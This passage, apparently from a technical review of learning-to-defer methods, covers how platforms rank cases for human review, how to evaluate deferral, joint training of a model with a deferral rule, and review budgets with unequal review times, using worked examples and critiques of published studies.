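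A platform may need several days of reviews to tell which ranking is better. Suppose it would defer 200 posts a day under either ranking, and 150 of them are the same. If the gap ranking's other 50 posts have gaps 0.10 higher on average than the uncertainty ranking's other 50, using the gap ranking prevents five more mistakes a day. With the variance of 0.51 from the earlier example, the standard error of that daily difference is about seven. The platform would need to review both sets of posts for about eight days for the advantage to reach two standard errors.

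A further problem in a live system is that reviewers decide only the deferred posts. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* explains what a platform can learn from such records. If the platform also runs the model on the deferred posts and knows the right answers, it can compute their realised gaps and average them. If it has no model decisions for those posts, it can compare the accuracy of people just above the cut-off with the accuracy of the model just below it. This *regression discontinuity design* estimates the gap at the cut-off, as long as the accuracy that people and the model would each achieve changes smoothly there. A manager can use the estimate to judge roughly what a few more reviews would be worth.

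Neither method covers posts far below the cut-off. For those, the platform needs *random audits*, in which reviewers check a random sample of the posts that the model would otherwise handle alone. Suppose the platform spends 180 of its 200 daily reviews on the ranking and 20 on audits of the other 9,820 posts. Each audited post then represents 491 posts. By weighting the audit results accordingly, the platform can estimate how many mistakes any other ranking would have prevented, although a precise estimate takes many days of audits. If the 20 posts that lose their reviews have an average gap of 0.10 and the audited posts have an average gap of 0.02, the audits lead to 1.6 more mistakes a day.

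### When the reviewer's answer counts as the truth

Measured gaps are also misleading if each case in a dataset has only one human label, used as both the reviewer's decision and the truth. The reviewer's loss is then zero on every case, so the measured gap is never negative.

With two possible labels and 0-1 loss, this measured gap is the rate at which the model and the reviewer disagree:

$$P(m \ne h) = P(\text{only the reviewer is right}) + P(\text{only the model is right}).$$

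The true gap is the probability that only the human is right minus the probability that only the model is right. The measured gap adds these two probabilities, so it is too large by twice the probability that only the model is right, and the error is largest where reviews do the most harm.

Suppose each of the eight cases has two possible labels, and the model and the reviewer err independently. They then disagree most often on D (0.50), A (0.49) and B (0.42), the same three cases that uncertainty ranking picks. If the reviewer's labels are treated as correct, deferring these three cases appears to cut the total loss from 2.65 to 1.24, but the actual loss falls only from 2.35 to 2.05. Deferring all eight appears to cut the loss to zero, but the reviewers' actual loss is 1.47. An organisation that evaluates its system this way will conclude that every extra review helps and that uncertainty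 ranking works well, regardless of how accurate its reviewers are.

### Doctors and a neural network

In 2019, Raghu and colleagues compared rankings using real doctors' decisions. A neural network and several doctors assessed photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and decided whether each patient needed a specialist. The correct answer was the grade that several doctors agreed on after discussion. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4%, but the doctors had a lower error rate on around 5% of the photographs.

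With the best division of the photographs, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. Some of this improvement came from second opinions, which were possible because the doctors had a fixed number of grades to give and fewer photographs to grade.

The study tried three rankings:

- The network's uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability that the patient needs a specialist.
- The difference between two predicted error rates, one for the doctors and one for the network, from two smaller networks.
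- The true difference between the two error rates.

Each ranking did better than the network alone or the doctors alone. Ranking by the predicted difference did better than ranking by uncertainty, and ranking by the true difference did much better than ranking by the predicted one. Raghu and colleagues conclude that better predictions could bring large gains. But some of that gain can't be achieved, because the true difference depends on the agreed diagnosis of the photographs being ranked.

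They also looked for photographs that the network could safely handle alone. Ranking by uncertainty identified 35% of the photographs on which the network made no errors, and ranking by the predicted difference identified 44%. On a second dataset, uncertainty did better. That dataset had no agreed diagnoses, so they used half of the doctors' grades for each photograph as the truth and the other half as the doctors' decisions. The predicted difference fell behind there because one of three training runs put two of the network's errors among the photographs that looked safest.

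The network that predicted doctors' errors was also limited because it learned from disagreement between doctors. Each training photograph's label showed whether one half of its grades led to the same decision as the other half. The network therefore could not learn to recognise photographs that mislead most doctors in the same direction.

### A better error predictor that cost more

The river study by Yu and colleagues tests only whether a better estimate of the model's error lowers the cost. Its simulated reviewers have the same accuracy every day, so a ranking can't gain from differences in human accuracy. The study compares Chow's rule, which uses the model's own probability, with a *learned risk score*, which predicts the model's errors from six kinds of signal, including the model's confidence, disagreement within its ensemble, and how unusual the day's measurements were.

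On 1,208 test days, the learned score ranked errors better than confidence did. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random error as riskier than a random correct prediction, was 0.889, against 0.869 for confidence. But the policy based on the learned score had a higher loss per day, 0.567 against 0.416 for Chow's rule.

The learned score led to reviews on 44.0% of days, compared with 31.0% under Chow's rule. The extra reviews, about 157, account for most of the difference of about 182 in total cost. The remaining 25 is a quarter of the cost of one missed warm day, so the test doesn't show that either policy was much better at catching costly errors. The AUC counts every pair of days equally, but the decision to review a cool prediction depends on whether its risk is above 1%. Yu and colleagues learned the score from 1,195 days, with errors on 8.2% of them, and say they would need a longer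 record to estimate such small risks.

Two learning-to-defer methods trained on reviewers' decisions did even worse, with losses of 1.048 and 1.310 per day. The simulated reviewers made errors at random on 10% of days, so their decisions contained no information about which days reviewers find hard.

The learned score helped when the model's confidence was badly wrong. With a deliberately overconfident model, it cut the daily cost from 1.478 to 0.566. Across 12 ordinary models, it had a lower daily cost than Chow's rule on six. A simple recalibration of the model's confidence, which used the same training data and also took account of the predicted class, had a lower daily cost than Chow's rule on six as well. The learned score's daily cost was on average 0.008 higher than the recalibration's, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.017. So most of the benefit seems to come from calibration,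 and the other signals seem to add little.

The study also shows how much the comparison depends on the model's cut-off. The model predicted warm water when the probability was above 1/2, although the loss from a missed warm day was 33 times that from a false alarm. Without any reviews, the loss was about 2.6 per day with that cut-off and 0.596 with a lower one chosen to account for the unequal losses. The learned score reduced the loss by 78% compared with the original model, but by only 5% compared with the model using the lower cut-off. If an organisation measures the gaps before adjusting the model's decisions to the loss, it will use reviewers to correct errors that a different cut-off would have avoided.

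### The accuracy that reviewers need

The *break-even reviewer accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the deferred cases, which reviewers must exceed to raise overall accuracy. In the river study, it was 93.05% for the learned score's policy, slightly above the model's 92.7% accuracy on all days. The deferred days were thus no more error-prone than average, because the policy selected for high-loss errors rather than frequent ones.

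Uncertainty ranking always gives the lowest break-even accuracy for a given number of reviews because it selects the cases on which the model does worst. This can make the ranking look better than it is. With three reviews on the eight cases, the break-even accuracy is 55% for uncertainty ranking and 65% for gap ranking. The reviewers average 82% accuracy across all eight cases, so a manager might expect them to exceed break-even by 27 percentage points under uncertainty ranking. But on the three cases it selects, they are right only 65% of the time, which is 10 points above break-even. On the three cases with the largest gaps, they are right 90% of the time, which is 25 points above break-even. The manager has to measure the reviewers' accuracy on the deferred cases to compare it with the break-even accuracy.

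A reviewer whose accuracy is below break-even may still reduce the cost if the errors they prevent are expensive. In the river study, with reviewers who were right 70% of the time and a policy that accounted for this, overall accuracy fell to 84.2%. The cost was 1.563 per day, less than the original model's 2.6 but much more than the 0.596 of the model with an adjusted cut-off.

### Wrong answers that reviewers can and cannot repair

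Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, studied how reviews differ in what they can achieve. They built a test set of 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained deliberate errors. Some errors, such as a wrong number, are easy to correct from the source, but others, such as an overstated scope, may have no single obvious correction.

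One queue ranked answers by the estimated risk $r$ that they were wrong. The other ranked them by *review value*, $r \times c \times h / q$, where $c$ is how readily a reviewer could correct the error, $h$ is its severity and $q$ is the cost of a review, which was the same for every answer. The model's expected loss is $rh$. If reviewers fix a share $c$ of the wrong answers and never make a correct one wrong, their expected loss is $rh(1-c)$. The gap is then $rch$, which gives the same ranking as review value.

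With 144 reviews, 20% of the total, the risk queue missed 60.5% of the wrong answers and the review-value queue missed 60.0%, the minimum possible with 360 wrong answers. But the review-value queue contained about 102 wrong answers that a review could repair, compared with about 43 in the risk queue. After repairs, the share of wrong answers still exposed was 0.716 for the review-value queue, 0.881 for the risk queue, and 0.911 for random choice.

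Another test held the risk estimate fixed and changed only the formula. Ranking by $r$ left 0.767 exposed, and ranking by $r \times c$ left 0.600, the lowest possible figure. Adding severity raised it to 0.667 because this measure counts all wrong answers equally. A ranking should use the same loss as the evaluation, and here only the ranking included severity.

These gains depend on what the benchmark defined as repairable, because no human reviewer took part. Park and colleagues assigned a value of $c$ to each type of error, from 1.00 for wrong numbers to 0.09 for overstated scope. Their outcome rules counted every wrong number as repairable and every case of overstated scope as unrepairable. The rules didn't copy the values of $c$, but both reflected the same view of which errors are easy to fix. A ranking that has to learn from real reviewers which ones those are would probably do worse.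 When the two components of $c$ were each 0.2 too high, the advantage disappeared, with 0.888 exposed under review value and 0.881 under risk.

The review-value queue also left more of the *severe* errors unreviewed. That is sensible if reviewers can't fix them, but the benchmark assumed, for example, that no review could repair a wrong conclusion, and human reviewers might well repair some.

### Escalating language models' judgments

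Many organisations now use language models to assess posts or other models' answers, and recent papers propose ways to escalate doubtful judgments. Most of these methods rank cases by uncertainty. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), cheap models judge first and pass uncertain cases to stronger models, with a guarantee on how often the final judgments agree with people's. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web, then flags the case for human review if it is still uncertain. Its cut-offs come from held-out cases with known answers. Such guarantees cover the judgments that the models keep, but they don't show whether a person would do better on the flagged cases.

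Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a predictor of language models' errors in content moderation. It combines the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and flags the model can set to mark the evidence or the policy as unclear. On a set of English texts, with GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the predictor escalated 148 judgments, while the best simple confidence measure escalated 331. The reported cost was \$38 with the predictor, \$132 with the confidence measure, and \$127 with no escalation.

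The comparison between the two methods is informative, but the reported savings are too large. The cost formula adds up the missed errors and the reviews, then subtracts the cost of every error that a review catches. A caught error is already absent from the missed errors, so the formula counts the saving twice. GPT-4o mini made 150 errors in the test. The published accuracy scores imply that the predictor caught 105 of them and the confidence measure 117. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. With one error as the unit and each saving counted once, the totals are:

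| Method | Missed errors | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Learned predictor | 45 | 148 | $45 + 0.64 \times 148 \approx 140$ |
| Best confidence measure | 33 | 331 | $33 + 0.64 \times 331 \approx 245$ |

The learned predictor still does much better than the confidence measure, but it saves about 7% compared with no escalation, whereas the reported costs imply a saving of 70%. At this price, even a perfect reviewer is worth using only where the model is wrong more than 64% of the time. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error and never overturn a correct judgment. If they were wrong on more than about 7% of the escalated posts, escalation would cost more than it saved.

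The predictor did worse on a set of videos in 12 languages. For three of the nine language models, its reported cost was no lower than that of the best confidence measure.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) ranked verdicts for review without predicting errors. They used people's comparisons of AI answers on four criteria and each person's overall choice. A simple rule picked a winner by weighting the criteria equally. The researchers queued the verdicts that would change under at least one weighting that gave each criterion between 20% and 40%. This queue held 8.32% of the verdicts and 263 of the rule's 487 errors, while a random queue of the same size would hold about 41. It did not clearly outperform queues of the same size chosen by learned risk rankings.

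Pan and colleagues distinguish finding an error from correcting it. The rule was right on 87% of the 2,002 queued verdicts about pairs for which the person had a clear preference. A reviewer would have to match the original person's preference more often than that to improve the results. On a different dataset, verdicts based on other people's scores disagreed with the original person's choice in 28.8% of the comparisons tested. This suggests a second person may not be accurate enough, although nobody tested reviewers on the queue itself.

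### When a noisy gap estimate is worth using

A gap estimate uses more information than the model's confidence but also adds the errors of the estimate of human loss. A rough calculation shows when the information is worth the errors. Suppose that confidence gives the model's expected loss exactly, and that this loss varies across cases with standard deviation $\sigma_M$. The reviewer's expected loss varies with standard deviation $\sigma_H$ and is unrelated to the model's, so the gap has standard deviation $\sigma_g = \sqrt{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_H^2}$. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the average gap among the deferred cases is

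$$\bar g + \rho\,\sigma_g\,\lambda_b.$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gap over all cases, $\rho$ is the correlation between the ranking score and the true gap, and $\lambda_b$ depends only on the budget and is about 2.42 for a budget of 2%. The score with the higher correlation is better at every budget.

For uncertainty ranking, $\rho$ is $\sigma_M / \sigma_g$. For an estimate of the gap with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma_e$, it is $\sigma_g / \sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. The estimate therefore does better when

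$$\sigma_e < \frac{\sigma_g\,\sigma_H}{\sigma_M}.$$

With $\sigma_M = 0.15$ and 200 reviews for 10,000 posts, the gain depends on how much reviewers' performance varies between kinds of post. If it varies little, with $\sigma_H = 0.05$, ranking by the true gaps would prevent only about four more mistakes than ranking by uncertainty, and ranking by estimated gaps would do worse than uncertainty ranking if the estimates had errors above about 0.05. If $\sigma_H = 0.15$, ranking by the true gaps would prevent about 30 more mistakes, and the estimates could have errors of up to 0.21 and still do better than uncertainty ranking. Actual losses don't follow bell curves, so these figures are only a guide.

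The value of estimating the gap therefore depends mainly on how much reviewers' accuracy varies and whether the platform can predict it. If a random audit shows similar accuracy on every kind of post, recalibrating the model's confidence is enough, and the river study suggests that a more elaborate method may raise costs. If reviewers often fail on posts in languages they don't speak, even a crude estimate for each language should help.

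A platform with little data can combine the two rankings by estimating the model's error from its calibrated confidence and subtracting a cautious estimate of human error, which stays close to the overall average until there is evidence for a different value. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of all posts but made three errors in ten reviews of posts in one language. If the platform gives the overall average the weight of 20 reviews, its estimate for that language is $(3 + 0.10 \times 20)/(10 + 20)$, or about 17%, instead of the raw rate of 30%.

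## Training the model for the cases it will keep

The rules so far treat the model as fixed and only choose which cases to send to reviewers. An organisation that trains its own model can also fit it to the cases that reviewers will not see. *Joint training* fits the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model specialises in the cases it will keep.

Suppose a platform scores posts for severity from 1 to 5, with squared error as the loss. Half the posts deserve a 1, 30% deserve a 2, and the remaining 20% are threats that deserve a 5. The model can only give every post the same score. The best single score is the average, 2.1, which gives an average loss of 2.29. Reviewers always give the right score and can take 20% of posts. The gap is largest on the threats, at 8.41, so reviewers get those, and the average loss falls to 0.61.

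The model still gives the other posts a 2.1, although none of them deserves more than a 2. The scores they deserve average 1.375, and a model that gives them all this score lowers the loss on them to 0.19. Its loss on each threat rises from 8.41 to 13.14, but this doesn't matter as long as reviewers decide the threats.

Retraining helps more when the budget is larger. If reviewers can take a share $b$ of posts, all of them threats, retraining saves $b/(1-b)$ times as much as the deferral itself. It adds 25% to the savings from deferral with a budget of 20%, but only about 2% with a budget of 2%. In this example, a moderation team that reviews 2% of posts would gain far more from choosing the right posts to review than from retraining the model for the rest.

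### When retraining lowers the loss

Okati and colleagues give a general condition for this. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\pi^*_\theta$ for the best deferral policy within the budget for that model, and $\theta_0$ for the parameters with the lowest loss over all cases. Let $V$ be the set of cases that $\pi^*_{\theta_0}$ defers. Proposition 4 states that if

$$\int_{V} \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(m_\theta(x), y)\big|_{\theta=\theta_0} \,\big|\, x\big]\,dP \neq 0, \quad \text{then} \quad L(\pi^*_{\theta_0}, m_{\theta_0}) > \min_\theta L(\pi^*_\theta, m_\theta).$$

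The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ measures how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. If a small change to the parameters of the best model for full automation would alter its total loss on the deferred cases, then that model isn't the best one to combine with reviewers.

The reason is that the gradient over *all* cases is zero at $\theta_0$, since otherwise a small change would lower the total loss. The gradients over the deferred and the kept cases therefore cancel. In the example, raising the single score from 2.1 changes the average loss at a rate of −1.16 from the threats and +1.16 from the other posts. Once reviewers take the threats, only the +1.16 remains, so lowering the score reduces the loss. Choosing a new deferral policy for the changed model can only reduce the loss further.

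Proposition 5 applies to any model, not just the best one for full automation. Let $K$ be the cases that a model with parameters $\theta'$ keeps under its own best policy. If

$$\int_{K} \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(m_\theta(x), y)\big|_{\theta=\theta'} \,\big|\, x\big]\,dP \neq 0,$$

then some other model in the class has a lower loss when combined with reviewers. The converse doesn't hold. A zero gradient on the kept cases rules out an improvement from small changes with the same division of cases, but a very different model might still do better.

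### Why the limits of the model class matter

Proposition 4 seems to contradict Charusaie and Samadi's result that a review budget doesn't change the best classifier. They prove this for any deferral rule in their Appendix G. For each set of features $x$, their classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. Deferral multiplies every answer's expected loss by $1 - r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to a reviewer and 0 if not, so the same answer is still best if the model keeps the case, and the model's answer makes no difference if a reviewer gets it.

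The two results assume different classifiers. Charusaie and Samadi allow any function of the features, so the classifier can change its answer on one kind of case without affecting the others. In the example, such a classifier would score the three kinds of post 1, 2 and 5, and retraining could not improve it. The condition in Proposition 4 would fail, because the answer would already be the best one for each $x$. Okati and colleagues search within a limited class of models, where the same parameters determine every answer, so fitting the threats better means fitting other posts worse. Joint training helps when the class is too limited to fit all the cases.

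Charusaie and colleagues put bounds on how much it can help. They compare it with *staged training*, which fits the classifier to all cases first and the deferral rule afterwards. They measure the complexity of a class by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. If the classifiers have VC dimension $d_H$ and the deferral rules $d_R$, the extra error from staged training in the worst case, $\Delta$, satisfies

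$$\frac{1}{d_H + 1} \le \Delta \le \frac{d_R}{d_H}.$$

This result is for two labels, 0-1 loss and unlimited data. A linear classifier with 30 features has a VC dimension of 31, so for some mix of cases and some reviewer, staged training raises the overall error rate by at least 1/32, or about 3 percentage points. Both bounds shrink as the classifiers become more complex, but the upper bound applies to the best-chosen pair of classes with those dimensions, so it is not a guarantee for any particular neural network.

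### The training algorithm

The algorithm of Okati and colleagues alternates between dividing the cases and updating the model. Each training case needs a right answer and at least one human decision. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes a *minibatch*, a small group of training cases, and computes the realised gap on each with the current model.
2. It sorts the minibatch by gap and drops up to a share $b$ of the cases, starting with the largest gaps. It never drops a case on which the model did better than the human.
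3. It updates the model's parameters by gradient descent on the remaining cases.
4. It repeats these steps for a set number of passes through the data.
5. It fits a second model, the deferral policy, to predict from a case's features whether the human would take it.

The last step is necessary because nobody knows the realised gap on a new case. It has the same weakness as the "defer" labels described earlier. A new case goes to a human if the policy's output is above a cut-off, which is chosen by cross-validation (testing different cut-offs on cases held out from training). The sorting adds little computing time.

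Using realised gaps in training can also bias the model. The realised gap depends on the right answer, so the algorithm may drop one case and keep another with identical features. Suppose that 60% of a certain kind of post is acceptable and 40% breaks the rules, and the features do not show which is which. The best decision is to leave them all up, which is wrong 40% of the time. Reviewers leave up all the acceptable posts, but also 80% of those that break the rules.

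In this example, the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and the model starts with a 40% probability of a violation. Its loss is 0.51 on the acceptable posts and 0.92 on the violations, while the reviewers' losses are 0 and 1.61. The realised gap is therefore 0.51 on the acceptable posts and −0.69 on the violations. With $b = 0.4$, the algorithm drops two-thirds of the acceptable posts and none of the violations. Violations now make up two-thirds of the remaining cases, so the model learns to remove every post of this kind, which is wrong 60% of the time. A platform could avoid this by dropping cases according to a gap estimated from their features.

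### What the guarantees cover

Proposition 6 states that the loss of the combined system falls in every round of training. It assumes that the curvature of the loss, as a function of the parameters, never exceeds some constant $\Lambda$, that the learning rate is below $1/\Lambda$, and that each round starts with the parameters from the round before. The proof shows that gradient descent lowers the loss on the kept cases when the division of cases is fixed, and that dividing the cases again by the threshold rule can't raise the total loss when the model is fixed.

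The loss stays the same once the gradient on the kept cases is zero. The proof also uses the exact gradient, while a minibatch gives only a noisy estimate. It keeps the division of cases between model and human fixed throughout a round, but the published pseudocode sorts each minibatch again with the current parameters.

Even when every round helps, the algorithm can stop far from the best solution. Suppose 45% of posts deserve a 1, 27.5% a 4 and 27.5% a 5, the model again gives every post the same score, and perfect reviewers can take 55% of posts. Starting from the best single score for all posts, about 2.93, the algorithm keeps all the 4s and some of the 1s for the model. It ends with a score of 2.83 and an average loss of 0.96. If it had kept only the 1s and scored them correctly, the loss would have been zero.

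Theorem 7 is supposed to limit this shortfall when the loss is convex. It assumes that the curvature lies between $\Lambda_{\min} > 0$ and $\Lambda_{\max}$, that the loss changes by at most $H$ per unit of change in the parameters, and that each round finds the best model for the current division. The final loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

$$\frac{4H^2\Lambda_{\max}}{\Lambda_{\min}^2(1-b)^2}.$$

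Okati and colleagues call this a global convergence guarantee, but it says very little. In the example where the algorithm gets stuck, both curvatures are 2 and $H$ is 8, so the bound is about 632, although the loss on a post can't exceed 16. The problem is general. If $\theta^*$ is the best set of parameters, the proof relies on two inequalities:

$$L(\pi^*_\theta, m_\theta) - L(\pi^*_{\theta^*}, m_{\theta^*}) \le \frac{\Lambda_{\max}}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \|\theta - \theta^*\| \le \frac{2H}{\Lambda_{\min}(1-b)}.$$

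Both hold for any parameters $\theta$, not only those the algorithm finds, so together they give half the bound in the theorem even for an untrained model. The evidence that the algorithm improves on its starting point therefore comes from Proposition 6 and experiments. The theorem doesn't apply to the neural networks in those experiments, because their loss isn't convex.

### The experiment with 72 cases

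Okati and colleagues generated 72 cases to illustrate the effect of a limited model class. Each case has one feature $x$ between −3 and 3. The right answer follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, but the slope $\theta$ is 1 in two ranges of $x$ and 5 in two others. The model can use only one slope, so it can't fit all four ranges. The simulated human's answers are right on average, with a different amount of noise in each range. The loss is the squared error.

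| Model | Deferral policy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all cases | None | 0.0053 |
| Fitted to all cases | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| Jointly trained | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| Jointly trained | Best for the model fitted to all cases | 0.0031 |

Joint training cut the loss by more than half compared with the best deferral for the original model, because the model could take over the two ranges where the human is noisiest. The true slope is 1 in these ranges, and the human's variances are 0.008 and 0.004. A model with a slope of 1 fits both exactly, so the human handles only the other two ranges, where the variances are 0.001 and 0.002. The expected loss is then $(0.001 + 0.002)/4 = 0.00075$, close to the reported 0.0009.

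The last row shows that the model and the deferral rule have to match. A company that installs a jointly trained model but keeps its old deferral rule may do worse than if it had changed neither.

The experiment is only an illustration. The reported losses are for the same cases that trained the model, and the joint training used $b = 1$, so the human could take any number of cases. The figure of 0.0053 also looks too low. With this design, even the best single slope should give an average loss of about 0.010 without reviews, and a sample of 72 cases would rarely have an average loss half that size. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

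### Tweets and galaxies

In 2021, Okati and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two datasets labelled by people. The first, Hatespeech, contains 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five people as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second is a random sample of 10,000 galaxy images from Galaxy Zoo, each labelled by at least 30 people as "early type" or "spiral". The team used a convolutional network for the tweets and a 50-layer residual network for the galaxies, with 60% of the cases for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

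They compared the algorithm with four others:

- *Full automation triage* trains the model on all cases and then fits a deferral policy in the same way as the new algorithm. This is the cleanest test of joint training, because only the model's training differs.
- *Score-based triage*, from Raghu and colleagues, also trains on all cases, but uses uncertainty ranking and always spends the whole budget.
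- *Confidence-based triage*, from Bansal and colleagues, drops cases during training but assumes that humans are equally accurate on every case.
- *Surrogate-based triage*, from Mozannar and Sontag, treats "defer" as one more label that the model can choose.

The new algorithm achieved the lowest test error on both datasets when humans could take up to 80% of cases on Hatespeech and 60% on Galaxy Zoo. These budgets are far above what a large platform could afford. With small budgets, the model still had to fit most of the cases, and its training loss stayed high. The loss fell considerably only when humans could take at least 40% of cases.

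The tests also favour human review, because they used the most common human answer as the correct one and drew the reviewer's decision at random from the same answers. If everyone misread a tweet in the same way, that misreading counted as correct.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers later found less of an advantage. Charusaie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the algorithm matches the performance of Mozannar and Sontag's method. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, found that both methods can fail badly on data that should suit joint training. They generated cases with 30 features that some linear classifier and linear deferral rule can together handle without error. None of the earlier methods they tested, joint or staged, came close to zero error. They also proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm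 can always find a linear pair that does noticeably better than random guessing, even when a perfect pair exists. An algorithm that improves the model in small steps will therefore sometimes get stuck.

Their own method minimises

$$-2\log\big(p_y + \mathbb{1}[h = y]\;p_{\text{defer}}\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the system gives to the right label and $p_{\text{defer}}$ the probability that it gives to deferring. If the human is wrong, only a higher $p_y$ lowers the loss. If the human is right, the system can either learn the label or defer, with no penalty for choosing one over the other. On the linear data, this method got close to zero error. On real photographs, tweets, criminal records and chest X-rays, it was only competitive with the best of the other methods, which included two that train the classifier without regard to the human. So joint training can make a large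 difference in a setting designed for it, but it seems to make much less in practice.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers judged the losses by an unsuitable standard. They usually proved *Bayes-consistency*, which means that minimising the loss over all possible functions gives the best system. But joint training under a budget adds nothing when all functions are allowed. *Realizable consistency* means that if a limited class of functions contains a perfect pair of model and deferral rule, minimising the loss over that class finds such a pair. Mozannar and colleagues proved this for their loss and left open whether any loss could have both properties. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) then gave losses that do.

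More recent papers find that some joint losses damage the classifier. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyses the loss of Mozannar and Sontag, which adds one penalty for missing the right label and another for not deferring when a human is right. With one human, cases the human gets right count twice as much in training as cases the human gets wrong. This is the opposite of specialisation because it directs more of the training to cases where the model is least needed.

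Penalizing each deferral is one way to enforce a budget, but *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reviews earlier findings that it also makes jointly trained classifiers underfit. The penalty has the effect of *label smoothing*, in which the training target gives some probability to wrong labels, and the classifier becomes more likely to confuse the right label with another.

Montreuil and colleagues separate the two tasks again. One part of their system learns the probability of each label, another learns the probability that each human or other expert is right, and the system compares these probabilities. On two photograph datasets and one land-cover dataset, their method was the only one tested that always beat a classifier working alone. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it learns the same label probabilities as an ordinary classifier, so its success is evidence for accurate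 estimates rather than for specialisation.

Many organisations cannot retrain the model, for example because they rent it from another company. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) argues that methods that train the predictors and the deferral rule together often overlook practical constraints. It studies a *two-stage* setting, where the predictors are fixed and only the deferral rule is learned.

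### When the reviewers are not there

A jointly trained model depends on reviewers taking the cases it fits badly. The next table shows the average loss for the earlier posts with scores of 1, 2 and 5 when reviewers can take fewer threats than planned.

| Share reviewed | Model for all posts | Model for a 20% budget | Model retrained for the actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
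| 15% | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 5% | 1.87 | 2.16 | 1.85 |
| 0% | 2.29 | 2.82 | 2.29 |

Below a share of about 11%, the specialised model does worse than the model trained without taking reviewers into account. Each missing review of a threat adds 13.14 to the loss instead of 8.41. The same calculation applies to the experiment with 72 cases. If nobody reviewed any cases, a model with a slope of 1 would have an average loss of about 0.018, compared with about 0.010 for the best single slope.

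Specialisation also makes reviews look more valuable. After joint training, the measured gap on threats shows that each review saves 13.14, but 4.73 of that saving exists only because the training made the model worse on threats. A manager who sees only the total may conclude that the team needs more people.

The cases at risk may also be the most important ones. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained models on chest X-rays in which one class made up 3.21% of the training cases. When the system deferred about 10% of all cases, the method of Mozannar and colleagues deferred 38.1% of that rare class. Two confidence-based methods deferred 48.3% and 46.0% of it, so heavy deferral of the rare class isn't limited to joint training.

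A model may do badly on deferred cases even if nobody trained it to, because a good deferral rule picks out hard cases. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) reports results for decision trees that pass some cases to a more complex model. On all nine datasets, the trees had higher error rates on the cases they passed on than on the cases they kept, for example 11.84% against 0.68% in detecting phishing. To measure how much specialisation worsens a model's performance on deferred cases, an organisation has to compare the jointly trained model with an ordinary one on the *same* cases.

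Mozannar and colleagues suggest a way to limit the risk, which is to mix the joint loss with an ordinary one:

$$\alpha \times \text{joint loss} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{ordinary loss on all cases}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the model can specialise fully. A lower $\alpha$ makes it fit the deferred cases too, which gives it more data to learn from. The method selects $\alpha$ by the accuracy of the combined system on held-out cases, with the human always available. An organisation that expects staff shortages should also include days with fewer reviews, or none, in that test. It can instead keep the ordinary model and its deferral rule as a backup, and switch to them when there are too few reviewers for specialisation to help. A method that leaves the model fixed, such as that of Soen and colleagues, needs no backup, because without reviewers the organisation still has the model it started with.

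## Unequal review times, several reviewers and cases that arrive over time

The exchange argument replaces a deferred case with one that has a larger gap. The replacement always fits the budget if every review takes equally long, any reviewer can take any case, and the whole batch is available at once. A moderation team may meet none of these conditions. A video takes longer to review than a sentence, a reviewer who reads Polish may not read Thai, and a post made at noon needs a decision before the evening's posts arrive.

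### Reviews that take different amounts of time

Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes and three posts to choose from.

| Post | Gap | Minutes | Gap per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 5 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.45 | 5 | 0.09 |

The best choice is B and C, which take exactly ten minutes and save 0.90. The exchange step would replace B with A, because A has the larger gap, but A and C together take 11 minutes. Ranking by gap per minute doesn't solve this, because it puts A first and leaves four minutes, which is too short for either of the other posts, so the reviewer saves only 0.60.

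If $c_i$ is the time that case $i$ takes and $C$ is the total time available, the task is to choose the set $S$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} g_i \quad \text{subject to } \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le C.$$

This is the knapsack problem, with gaps as the values and minutes as the weights. Ranking by gap per minute would be optimal if a reviewer could do a fraction of a review and get the same fraction of the saving. The exchange argument would then apply to minutes instead of cases, moving time from cases with a lower gap per minute to cases with a higher one. The reviewer would do all of A and four-fifths of B, and save $0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.45 = 0.96$.

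Four-fifths of a review usually doesn't give four-fifths of the benefit, but this *fractional solution* is still useful as an upper limit, because no actual choice of posts can save more than 0.96. It differs from the ranking only in its last, partial review, so the ranking falls short of the best set by less than one case's gap. One case's gap is a lot with three posts, but for a team with 1,000 minutes of review time a day, the shortfall is less than one mistake a day under 0-1 loss.

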